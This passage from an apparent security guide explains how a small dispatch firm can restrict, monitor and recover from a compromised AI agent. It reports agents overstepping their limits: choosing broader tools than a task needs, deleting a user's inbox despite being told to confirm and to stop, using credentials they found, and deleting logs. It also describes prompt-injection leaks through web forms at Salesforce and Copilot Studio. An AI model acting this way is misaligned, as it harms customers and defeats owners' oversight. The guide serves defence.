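In the gym case, a flaw gave the agent a power it should not have had. Agents also use powers that their owners have granted but the task doesn't require. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models did this in 544 simulated scenarios.

Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools. All six could complete the task, but three had wider powers than the task needed, such as administrator rights or access to unrelated data. For a calendar question, for example, the agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. The agent had up to five turns, and the narrower tools sometimes returned a temporary fault such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying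 all three narrower ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. It chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, if the function that moves one booking times out twice, a dispatch agent might use one that rewrites the whole schedule.

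Yang and colleagues also added instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before using a broader one. These instructions lowered the rate, but had less effect once the narrow tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, as it reduced one small model's rate from 68.8 to 62.5 percent but raised another's from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

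Training aimed at this habit worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0 percent with little loss of general ability. That is still more than one scenario in four, and a heating company will not retrain a model. It can get a more reliable result by not giving the agent the broad tool. Function limits also stopped most of the attacks in Alhindi's tests, and an agent whose only function moves a single booking has no broader tool to use instead.

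### Limits on number and value

An agent that can cancel only one booking at a time could still cancel 40 in a row, so the cancellation function also needs a limit. If customers normally cancel two jobs a day, the contractor can write the function to stop after four and send further requests to the office. A mistake or an attack could then cancel at most four jobs before a person gets involved.

The function should count cancellations across all conversations, because an attacker could otherwise start a new conversation for each one. Limits on value also need a daily total, because an agent that may send invoices of up to $500 could split a false charge of $5,000 into ten invoices.

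The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises capping tool calls and retries, which keeps an agent from repeating a failed step indefinitely. After two failures, the runtime can pass the task to a person before the agent looks for another way to complete it.

A stranger can use up this limit, as they can the model's spending cap, by making and cancelling false bookings. Real customers who want to cancel then have to wait for the office to do it, which is much less harmful than an empty schedule.

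Limits on an agent's actions can't prevent a missed emergency, because the harm comes from the agent failing to act. The firm can let the agent raise a job's urgency but allow only a person to lower it. When a customer chooses a menu option such as "gas smell" or "water coming through the ceiling", fixed code can call the on-call technician without waiting for the model to assess the request. If nobody accepts the job within ten minutes, the same code can call the owner.

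### Delays, drafts and undo

A delay holds an action for a short time so that someone can stop it. The text-messaging function might hold cancellation notices for ten minutes before sending them. Ordinary code can also watch the queue and freeze it when five notices arrive together. Arrival times and emergency messages have to go out immediately, so they need tighter templates instead of a delay.

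A draft waits until a person sends it. Drafts suit replies to complaints and invoices with unusual charges, where an hour's wait does little harm. The agent must not have permission to send them.

Reversible deletion keeps the old record and marks it as cancelled. For the example firm, the cancellation function could store the customer, technician and appointment time, and hold the slot for an hour before offering it to anyone else. Without that hold, the office could restore the record but find another customer in the slot. The gym's software apparently let the agent remove someone from the list but not put them back.

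Backups protect against damage that nobody notices in time, provided the agent can't delete them. At PocketOS, the backups the company could see disappeared along with the live data. The example firm can have a separate program copy its customer, job and invoice records to another provider every night, using a login that the agent never holds. The program's key should allow it to add copies but not erase earlier ones. The copies also need encryption because they contain customers' addresses.

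If the platform's records vanish at four in the afternoon, a firm that relies on a nightly copy loses that day's new bookings and other changes, so it is worth sending each technician the next day's schedule before the office closes. The contractor should practise restoring the records before the firm needs to, because an export may leave out attachments or the links between customers and jobs.

None of this can recall a text message that contains an entry code, or recover the morning a technician lost driving to a false address. Actions like these need a check before the agent takes them.

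### How well people review requests

The usual check is a prompt asking a person to approve or deny the action, and the runtime or the function has to enforce it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

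Even an enforced prompt depends on someone reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97 percent of prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

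A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. The software vendor Hyrax reports Anthropic's finding that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated classifier blocked 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier its default, and Johann Rehberger's targeted attacks have since got past the same system. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

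Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files.

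Yan's experiment is closer to the situation in a dispatch office because its 113 participants worked outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let 40 percent of these extra actions through. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the simulated day, about eight seconds per action. Some of the extra actions might have seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent approved. But 35 percent let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

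Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who reviewed each action individually. Yan added participants to the group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the individual counts. It still suggests that marking everything "ask" only postpones an owner's decisions until a busier time.

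### What an approval request should show

Better information helps reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the final request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

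They gave 80 people 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
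| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Results improved further with the summary, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Office staff might approve hundreds of safe requests before an unsafe one arrives, so they would probably be less alert.

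For the example firm, a good approval prompt would read "Move 11 jobs from Thursday to Friday; 11 customers will get a text; the texts cannot be recalled." The office would learn very little from a prompt that only names the function, such as "update_schedule". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should write the prompt from the actual request, because a malicious instruction could lead the model to describe the action falsely.

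*Let the Agent Do It?* also discusses what "deny" means when an agent can get the same result another way. If the office denies a request to move the 11 jobs, the agent might move them one at a time. A denial should therefore stop the agent from changing those jobs in any way until a person releases them.

### Sorting the example firm's actions

The owner can keep approvals rare by letting code handle whatever it can check. Suppose the eight technicians complete five jobs each, or 40 a day, and each job needs a booking, a confirmation, an arrival text and an invoice. Assume also that:

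- customers move one job in ten and cancel one in twenty;
- one invoice in eight is above $500 or contains a price that isn't on the firm's list;
- one job in ten brings a question that no template answers;
- one job in twenty needs a new address or phone number;
- one job in forty leads to a refund request.

These shares are invented, and a real firm should replace them with two weeks of its own counts.

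| Action | Treatment | Rule | Approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a job | Automatic | Free slot, qualified technician, address in the service area | 0 |
| Send a confirmation or arrival time | Automatic | Fixed template, to the number on the booking | 0 |
| Move a job | Limited | Customer confirms from the number on file; eight a day | 0 |
| Cancel a job | Limited | Same confirmation; four a day; office can restore it | 0 |
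| Send an invoice | Limited | List prices, up to $500 each, with a daily total; the rest need approval | 5 |
| Answer an unusual question | Approved | Agent drafts, a person sends | 4 |
| Change an address or phone number | Approved | Office calls the old number first | 2 |
| Refund a payment | Approved | A person issues it in the payments service | 1 |

The table omits entry codes and permanent deletion because the agent has no function for either. Emergencies go straight to the on-call technician.

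The total is

40 × (1/8 + 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) = 12 approvals a day.

The required approvals take about seven minutes, plus two phone calls, if each takes 33 seconds, the median time for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. If the owner required approval for every action, the office would get 173 requests a day, which would take about an hour and a half at the same pace. A busy dispatcher would be tempted to click through them in 23 minutes, at the eight seconds per action in Yan's experiment.

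Twelve prompts a day is well below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers blocked so little, but a habit of approving requests can also form over weeks, and these experiments did not measure that. The owner can check for it by occasionally adding a false request to the real ones, such as a refund to a customer who never paid, and seeing whether the office rejects it.

Approvals should go through a login that the agent can't use, or the agent could approve its own requests. A request that nobody answers should expire without taking effect, so a refund requested at 2 a.m. isn't issued unless someone approves it.

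## Detecting misuse, cutting off access and bearing the loss

With only 12 approvals a day, most of the example firm's dispatch work runs without anyone watching, so the owner needs other ways to notice misuse. This can go unnoticed for weeks, as happened with the stolen key at METR.

### Records the agent can't change

After an incident, the owner has to find out what the agent read, which tools it called and what changed as a result. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises keeping a log of prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources the agent opened.

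OpenClaw records much of this on the computer it runs on. According to OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, it keeps transcripts in the agent's folder and the gateway's log in a temporary folder. An agent with shell access under the same login can edit or delete both.

An agent might delete logs even without an attack. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

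The firm's providers and its broker keep records that the agent can't reach, as long as its keys don't permit deletion.

| Record | Who keeps it | What the owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming messages | Mail service, text-messaging service, web form | What the agent read, and when |
| Tool requests and results | OpenClaw transcript, copied elsewhere | What the model asked for |
| Records opened and jobs changed | Field service platform | Which customers the incident affects |
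| Texts sent | Text-messaging service | Who received what |
| Refunds and payment links | Payments service | Whether money moved |
| Requests that used a key | Broker | Which service the agent contacted |
| Blocked connections | Firewall or proxy | Where the agent tried to send data |

The contractor should check how long each provider keeps these records and whether the firm's plan includes them. The nightly backup program can also copy the transcripts. The broker's log should contain job numbers instead of addresses and entry codes, so that it doesn't become another copy of the customer list.

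No single log is enough to detect misuse, because misuse through the agent produces valid entries. ASD's ACSC describes an attacker who approves payments through a purchasing agent, leaving audit logs that look legitimate. Comparing records from different systems helps. If the platform shows 3,000 lookups at 2:14 a.m. and a web form arrived at 2:13, the owner knows to read that form first. If the text-messaging service lists 60 texts and the transcript shows only 12, someone has altered the transcript or is using the key elsewhere.

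### Cheap alarms

A spending alert can reveal a stolen model key, but billing data may arrive a day late. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log records a request within minutes, so an alert based on activity is much faster than one based on cost.

The same approach works for dispatch. The example firm sends about 80 routine texts a day for its 40 jobs, so the contractor could set an alert for more than 30 in an hour. Each text in the attack described earlier contains two customers' details, so the owner would get the alert after about 60 of the 3,000 customers' details had leaked. A second alert could flag an unusual number of customer lookups.

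The owner should also turn on sign-in alerts for the mailbox, the platform and the payments service. These alerts catch a thief who logs in from a new place, but they miss an attacker who works through the agent, because the agent's requests come from the office as usual. All alerts should go to the owner's phone, since an agent that handles the office mailbox could delete an emailed warning.

### Planted keys

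A planted key, or honeytoken, is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it is a warning. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* explains how to create one with Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. The owner picks a type, enters an email address for alerts and saves the fake key where a thief would look. This requires no account or extra software.

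A fake AWS key suits the example firm because the firm has no AWS account. The owner can save the key on the office computer in a file that looks like an old backup of the firm's keys. A thief who copies the file and tries the key from any computer sets off the alarm. An agent that searches for credentials and uses what it finds, as the one at PocketOS did, also sets it off. The alert can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive. Planted web links are less useful because people and ordinary programs also follow them, which causes false alarms.

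*AI Agents vs. Canaries* (Brucato, 2026) reports a test by Tracebit, a company that sells such decoys. Ten AI models made 951 attempts to take over AWS accounts, taking 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy gave a warning first, a median of eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action. Because the free service's warnings can be delayed, a small firm using it might receive the warning after that action. Zeltser also notes that a skilled attacker can recognise decoys hosted by Thinkst.

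A planted key won't detect a poisoned booking request that uses only the agent's permitted tools, so the owner can also add an invented customer to the platform, with a phone number and email address used nowhere else. If a stranger calls the number or emails the address, somebody has probably copied the customer list.

### The order of response

Suppose the planted key sets off an alarm at 6:40 on a Tuesday morning, and the agent still has its shell. The owner can respond in this order:

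1. **Stop the agent.** Unplug the office computer's network cable and turn off its Wi-Fi, but leave the computer on, because shutting it down erases evidence in memory. The agent can no longer reach its model, and an intruder loses the connection. If the firm has a broker, disconnect that too.
2. **Revoke the keys** from a phone or another computer that the agent never used, beginning with those that could do the most damage.
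3. **Preserve the logs.** Download each provider's records before they expire. Have the contractor copy the transcripts, and note the time, the OpenClaw version and what the attacker sent.
4. **Remove what the attacker left.** Erase the computer and reinstall everything. Don't copy back the agent's old skills, scheduled jobs or stored notes.
5. **Check the work.** Compare jobs, addresses, phone numbers and bank details with a backup from before the incident. Look for unexpected refunds, logins and mail-forwarding rules.
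6. **Issue new keys,** each with a narrower scope than the last, and reopen one booking channel at a time.

For the second step, the owner needs a written list of keys with a link to the page that cancels each one.

| Order | Access to cancel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office mailbox | Whoever reads it can reset passwords for other accounts |
| 2 | Field service platform | Addresses and entry codes; every job |
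| 3 | Payments service | Refunds and false payment links |
| 4 | Text messaging | Fraudulent texts in the firm's name |
| 5 | Model provider | Cost, up to the spending cap |
| 6 | Calendar | Technicians' hours |

A forgotten hosting key that can delete data belongs near the top of the list. If the agent had no shell and the logs contain only calls to fixed functions, the firm can probably skip the reinstallation, but it still has to find and remove the poisoned message.

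### Why new keys fail on a compromised computer

If an owner changes keys on the infected computer, the attacker's program can read the new ones too. An intruder may also stay connected after a password change. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, in which replacing a device's token did not end sessions that were already open.

Some malware also reacts when its victim cancels a key. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, analyses an attack on keyv and cacheable, two code packages that many other programs include. On 4 August an attacker published versions that stole keys and installed a program that tested a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If the token had stopped working, the program ran whatever command the attacker had chosen. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes similar malware from May, which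 deleted the user's home folder. An agent with a shell could install such a package during an ordinary task.

Unplugging the computer is safe because the watcher then receives no response from GitHub and does nothing. Marinho recommends revoking keys only after cleaning the machine, and Infinum planned to wait until it had made a forensic copy. Waiting protects the computer's contents, but the stolen keys keep working. The example firm has backups and can replace an office computer more easily than 3,000 entry codes, so it is better off revoking the keys at once from another device. Before doing so, it must unplug any other machine that may have the same malware. It must then keep the infected computer offline until the contractor has erased it.

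### Running dispatch by hand

The firm can keep working while the agent is shut off. Staff can still use the field service platform through their own logins, with new passwords, unless the attacker has taken over the whole account. If the platform is unavailable, the technicians start from the schedule the office sent them the evening before.

Someone forwards the booking line to a person, who writes down each caller's name, number, address, fault and preferred time. If a call takes five minutes, 40 bookings take about three hours and 20 minutes. Technicians can phone the next customer from the van, and invoices can wait.

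Practising this for one morning also prepares the firm for an outage. *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, an article by the law firm Shumaker, reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two of its models to comply with a US government order about foreign users.

### Telling customers

Whether the firm must notify customers depends on where it operates and what leaked. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. According to its *Personal data breaches*, an organisation must report certain breaches to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, where feasible. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people without undue delay. The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law, but its *Reporting processes* still lists the 72-hour rule.

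A stranger with an address and a working entry code can get into a building, so this leak would probably count as high risk. The deadline includes weekends, so a firm that discovers the leak at 5 p.m. on Friday has until 5 p.m. on Monday.

The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) describes how hackers took data on 79,404 people from Advanced, a supplier to the health service. The data included instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care at home. The ICO, as regulator, fined Advanced £3.07 million for poor security. Much of the data was medical, so the fine is no guide to what a heating firm would pay.

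California's rule sets a fixed deadline for telling customers but covers fewer kinds of data. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify affected residents, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). It may take longer if the police need a delay or if it is still determining the scope of the breach.

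The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), defines personal information as a name combined with an item such as a social security number, medical information or the details needed to access a bank account. A username or email address with its password also counts. Home addresses and door codes are not listed, so a leak of only names, addresses and entry codes does not appear to trigger this law, although the same leak with customers' portal passwords would. If the breach occurs at the platform company and the stolen data meets the definition, the company must tell the firm immediately, and the firm must then notify its customers.

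The example firm should warn customers in either place, because they can't change a code they don't know has leaked. The office can start with the customers whose codes still work. It can phone them, because a text with a link would look like another fraud.

### Liability for what the agent does

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule applies from 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

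The rule does not make a firm automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's older negligence rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If a burglar uses a leaked entry code, the customer would still have to show that the example firm was careless and that this led to the burglary, but the firm could not defend itself by blaming the agent.

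A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, ordering the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*. The decision doesn't bind courts in other countries.

Beyond this, lawyers are mostly predicting. Shumaker expects claimants to argue that it is negligent to give an agent broad access without adequate testing, monitoring or transaction limits. It also suggests that a customer could hold a firm to a refund or discount it had not authorised, because the agent appeared to have the authority to grant it. A log showing that someone clicked "approve" on a vague prompt might not count as real oversight. These arguments are plausible, but Shumaker cites no court judgment about a hijacked dispatch agent.

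The firm can't count on its providers to share the loss. Google told the Mexican company with the $82,000 bill that customers must secure their own keys, while AWS reduced another customer's bill after negotiation. Shumaker advises checking an agreement's terms on security, notice of incidents and indemnification (who pays if a third party sues).

### What insurance may cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from the general liability policies that pay when a contractor injures someone or damages property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. If the example firm's agent logs a caller's report of a gas smell as a routine job and an explosion follows, the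 insurer could use that wording to refuse the claim.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions by 31 July 2026, with 2,369 in force. These records don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have no current plans to use the exclusions they have filed, but an owner may find one at the next renewal.

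Cyber insurance is more promising. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* calls it the most stable source of cover for AI-related losses, because many insurers treat them as ordinary data breaches, unauthorised access or fraud. But Ropes & Gray warns that a mistake by the AI usually doesn't trigger such a policy.

| Loss at the example firm | Policy to check first | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the customer list | Cyber | Whether the firm met the policy's security conditions |
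| The agent cancels 40 jobs by mistake | Cyber or errors and omissions | No outsider broke in |
| A thief uses the model key | Cyber | Whether it covers misuse after the break-in |
| The agent misfiles an emergency and a house is damaged | General liability | A generative AI exclusion |
| A false message redirects a supplier's payment | Crime or cyber | Whether the wording covers deception of an agent |

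The answers to these questions depend on each policy's wording, so the owner should ask a broker in writing. Some insurers provide cover only if the firm discloses how it uses and controls AI, so the owner should describe the agent's access accurately, including any shell access.

Buying separate cover is difficult. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-regulated insurers that replaces the cover that the exclusions remove. InsureYourAgent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors* (2026) reports that in March HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses, which is sold through other insurers. Owners can ask whether their current insurer offers it.

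## Choosing between a vendor's agent, a workflow service and a self-run agent

An owner who runs an agent on the office computer has to set up all of these restrictions or pay someone to do it. With a vendor's agent or a workflow service, another company does part of that work. ServiceTitan and Housecall Pro sell agents built into their field service platforms. Workflow services such as Zapier, Make and n8n pass information between online accounts in a sequence of steps the owner sets up in advance, and a language model can handle one of those steps.

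### One booking in three arrangements

A workflow might start when a new web form arrives. A model then chooses a fault type from a list, as the reader does in the example firm's new intake, and a later step uses a stored key to create the job. Because the builder has fixed the steps, malicious instructions in the notes can't make the model add one or look up another customer. But if the builder lets the model decide which steps to run, the workflow becomes an agent that can use every account connected to it.

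A platform's own agent has more freedom. Sacra's investor research piece *Bundled AI Wins in Field Service* notes that such an agent can read live job data without separate connections between tools. A small business therefore needs no platform key on its own computer, and the agent has no shell there. But a malicious instruction can make the agent misuse any records and actions the vendor has opened to it, and the owner may have no way to restrict that access.

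| | Platform's own agent | Workflow with a model in one step | Self-run agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | The vendor, which also holds the customer records | The service, or the firm if it hosts n8n itself | The firm, often in a plain-text file |
| What a poisoned instruction can reach | Records and actions the vendor has opened to the agent | The answer that one step produces | Every file, key and internet address the agent can use |
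| Who applies repairs | The vendor | The service, or the firm if it hosts n8n itself | The firm |
| What it costs | Platform subscription, sometimes an add-on | Usually a subscription that rises with use, plus model fees | Model fees, a computer and a contractor's time |
| What it can't do | Work outside the platform | Steps that nobody planned | Run without someone to maintain it |

### Flaws and thefts at vendors

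A vendor's agent can also follow a stranger's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in 2025 in the agents sold by Salesforce, a customer-record software company. An attacker could put instructions in a web enquiry form, and an agent that later read the enquiry could leak customer records. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce restricted the agents to trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that an attacker could have used.

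This attack works like the poisoned booking request, but in another company's software, and the repair did not end the problem. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security found that public forms could again make Salesforce's agents leak data, and could do the same to agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies released patches.

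Researchers found those flaws, but criminals carried out the 2025 data theft involving Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that attackers used access tokens associated with Drift to copy large volumes of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. They didn't need a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

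Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the service as potentially compromised, because the attackers had also accessed a very small number of email accounts. The attackers had searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, so a login saved in a customer note could have let them into another account.

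Kaseya's *The week in breach news* reports the same pattern in June 2026, when hackers stole customers' Salesforce data through an integration run by Klue, a market intelligence company. The victims included cyber security firms, so even a customer with its own security staff can lose data through a vendor's mistake.

Trade firms create this exposure when they connect AI tools to their platform. IBTimes UK's *Top AI Software for Home Service Businesses* (2026) compares five products that cover call handling, scheduling, reviews, job documentation and sales coaching. An owner who bought a separate tool for each of these tasks could give five more companies access to customer data.

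Contractors tend to grant these tools full permissions so that the connection works, according to ServiceTitan's *Keeping your data, and your company, safe in the AI era* (2026). Luke Peluso, technology manager at a South Carolina contractor, tried a call-analysis tool that cost about $99 a month. The tool only needed to read data, but its vendor asked for permission to change it too. When Peluso asked why, the vendor said "that's just our scope", and he declined. ServiceTitan recommends starting with the vendors in its own marketplace. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but those vendors have at least passed a security review.

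Companies that handle dispatch data have had incidents of their own:

- Gibson (2026), in *Cartrack breach exposes customer data*, reports that ransomware hit the vehicle-tracking company Cartrack on 26 August and may have exposed customers' information. Cartrack had its platform running again within a day.
- Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, describes three databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair company, that anyone could open online. SC Media adds that they held more than 2.1 million text files of scheduling conversations and nearly 1.4 million recordings of customers' calls, and that the exposed details included home addresses.

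The Sears case shows how much data an AI scheduling system can accumulate when it keeps every conversation. Before signing up, the example firm can ask a vendor how long it stores transcripts and recordings, and choose the shortest period offered.

One theft at Drift put hundreds of companies at risk, whereas a key file stolen from the example firm's office would expose only that firm. These cases don't show that vendors' agents fail more often than self-run ones, because nobody has counted the firms that use each.

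### Keys stored in a workflow service

A workflow service holds a key for every account it connects, so a flaw in the service can expose all those keys. n8n, a workflow service that a firm can rent in the cloud or run on its own server, has had several serious flaws.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's advisory *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (13 January 2026) rates one flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could read sensitive information on the system without logging in, and perhaps do more, depending on the owner's setup. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in automation tool*, attackers could read files once a web form built with n8n was open to the internet. Experts disagreed about how critical that made the flaw.

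Businesses normally take online bookings through a public form. The Stack reports that the security firm Cyera told n8n users to update it, keep it off the internet and require a login for every form. A heating company can't ask a stranger to log in before reporting a broken boiler, but it can install the update and collect bookings through a form hosted elsewhere.

n8n had released the repair without publicity on 18 November 2025, eight weeks before the Singapore advisory. A firm that installed every update promptly was protected throughout, but one that waited for a warning was not.

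Other flaws put the stored keys at risk more directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* reports that any logged-in user could take control of the server and steal every credential on it, both in n8n's cloud and on customers' own machines. Researchers bypassed the first fix within 24 hours, and n8n fixed both flaws in January. In February the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of another flaw that could let an attacker run code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54305* (2026) describes a June flaw that let a logged-in user overwrite or revoke another user's stored credentials.

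Geordie AI (2026), a security vendor, noted in March that CISA, the American cyber security agency, had listed an earlier n8n flaw among those attackers are known to have exploited. Attackers need a login to use several of the flaws, so a firm where only the owner has an account is less exposed than one with 50 users. These advisories don't cover Zapier or Make.

An owner can limit the damage by connecting only the accounts that a workflow uses and giving each key only the permissions the workflow needs. A workflow that only books jobs, for example, does not need the payments key.

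### Repairs, outages and cost

A firm that runs its own agent has to notice and install every fix, including those for OpenClaw's sandbox and control-panel flaws. A vendor can fix its own service without waiting for customers to act, but its customers depend on it to discover problems. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* include one from ServiceTitan about a hack on 8 August 2025 that the company discovered nine weeks later, on 10 October. The hack affected 36 people, a small number for a platform of that size, and it is unclear from the notice whether they were employees, contractors or homeowners.

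An outage on a shared platform affects the firms that use it. Pingoru's *ServiceTitan incident* (2026) records a fault that disrupted job booking for 78 minutes on 24 February, during the American working day. If the example firm's 40 daily bookings arrive evenly over eight hours, a 78-minute outage delays six or seven of them.

Prices are hard to compare because the three arrangements include different things. *ServiceTitan Review (2026)*, from the unofficial review site B2B Sales Tools, puts the typical annual cost of ServiceTitan at $80,000 to $300,000, including setup and add-ons. It isn't clear what size of firm that range describes, and the price covers the whole platform, not only the agent. For a firm that already pays for a platform, the relevant cost is only the extra charge for the agent. Housecall Pro, for instance, sells its call-handling agent as an add-on, according to Sacra.

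Workflow services usually charge by the number of runs or steps. At 40 bookings a day, 22 working days a month and five steps per booking, the example firm would use 4,400 steps a month. It can check that figure against a service's price list.

OpenClaw is free, but setting it up and maintaining it costs money. Suppose a contractor charges $100 an hour, takes 30 hours to build the restrictions and then spends two hours a month on updates and repairs. The first year costs $5,400, plus $720 for the model at $60 a month. These figures are assumptions, not quotes. A quote for the setup alone would leave out the $2,400 for updates and repairs. The owner also needs someone to call when the agent stops working in a cold week, a problem Peluso raises by asking contractors who build software with AI how they will go on vacation.

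### The six agencies' advice

Six agencies from five countries published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's version advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests looking for lower-risk ways to handle a repetitive task, or dropping the task if it has little value.

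The example firm's original agent fails this test on every point, since it has a shell, five keys and 3,000 customers' entry codes. The advice, read strictly, also rules out many vendors' dispatch agents, because they handle customers' addresses. The scheduling agent in the new intake comes much closer to passing, because it handles no customer records.

The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and many of their recommendations assume a staff that a heating company doesn't have.

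| Recommendation | What the example firm can do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Start with low-risk tasks and widen access gradually | Reminders first, bookings later | Owner |
| Let people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval | Sort the actions in advance | Owner, then a contractor |
| Give the agent the minimum access | Narrow keys and fixed functions | Mostly a contractor |
| Replace long-lived keys with ones that expire after the job | Only where a service offers them | Contractor |
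| Attack the agent regularly to find weaknesses | Send a few poisoned test bookings | Contractor, in part |
| Check the agent's reports against several independent monitors | Compare providers' records after an alarm | Owner, in part |
| Require fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged request | Nothing practical | Software developers |

A firm without security staff can therefore follow the main principle but not the full programme. The guidance addresses some of its lists to developers and vendors, but suggests that organisations refer to them when choosing an agent. An owner can turn these lists into questions for a vendor, such as whether its agent can change its own permissions. A firm with eight technicians has little power to make a vendor change its product, but it can choose a different product.

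### The guide for small businesses

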